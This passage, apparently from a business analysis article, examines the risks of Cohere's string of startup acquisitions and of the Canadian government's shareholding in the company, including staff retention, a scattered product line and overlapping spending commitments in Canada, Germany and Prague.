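If Aleph Alpha adds about 200 people and AISLE adds 50, roughly a quarter of Cohere's staff will have joined through acquisitions in a single year. At the time of the Reliant deal, Cohere listed offices in seven cities: Toronto, San Francisco, London, New York, Montreal, Paris and Seoul. With Berlin, Heidelberg and Prague added, a company of little more than 1,000 people will be spread across ten cities.

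Staff who leave could take much of the acquisitions' value with them. AISLE's record depends partly on its staff, and Fort has already moved into a wider job. Losing a few more people could seriously harm a team of 50. cubic is so small that a single departure might end product development. Giving employees shares gradually would reduce this risk, but only while they expect Cohere to hold its value.

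The products have little in common except that their customers need privacy. A drug company searching medical papers and a defence ministry scanning its code will ask for different features and need advice from different experts. Each product also needs versions that run without an internet connection. A large software company can support dozens of such products, but Cohere may end up with several that are each slightly worse than a specialist company's product.

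Cohere could reduce the problem by making North the common base and dropping whatever doesn't fit. That would suit most customers but be hard on teams that use cubic today. It would also help show whether Cohere bought these startups for their products or mainly for their people.

### Public money at risk

The Canadian government shares these risks as a shareholder. Its full investment would be almost C$40 for every person in Canada. If Cohere's value fell back to its September 2025 level of US$7 billion, shares bought for C$1.6 billion would be worth about C$440 million. Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to be repaid first in a sale, which could reduce the loss, but that right is worth little if the company has spent its money and has no buyer.

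The government wants more than a financial return, so the investment could disappoint shareholders and still do some good. Data centres that Cohere pays for in Canada would remain useful to other companies, and engineers who learned their trade at Cohere could start their own companies. But the government could have paid for computing directly, without tying so much of the benefit to one company's success.

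Cohere's promises in different countries may also compete for the same money. The C$1.7 billion for Canadian computing equals almost a quarter of the full Series E. If the reported pledge of 4 billion dollars for research is in Canadian dollars and separate from that, the two total C$5.7 billion. Cohere has also promised to invest in Germany and Prague. The commitments run over several years, and growing revenue could pay for some of them. But if growth slows, the Prague centre may be easier to cut than Canadian jobs and computing, because only the Canadian commitments have a government shareholder checking on them.
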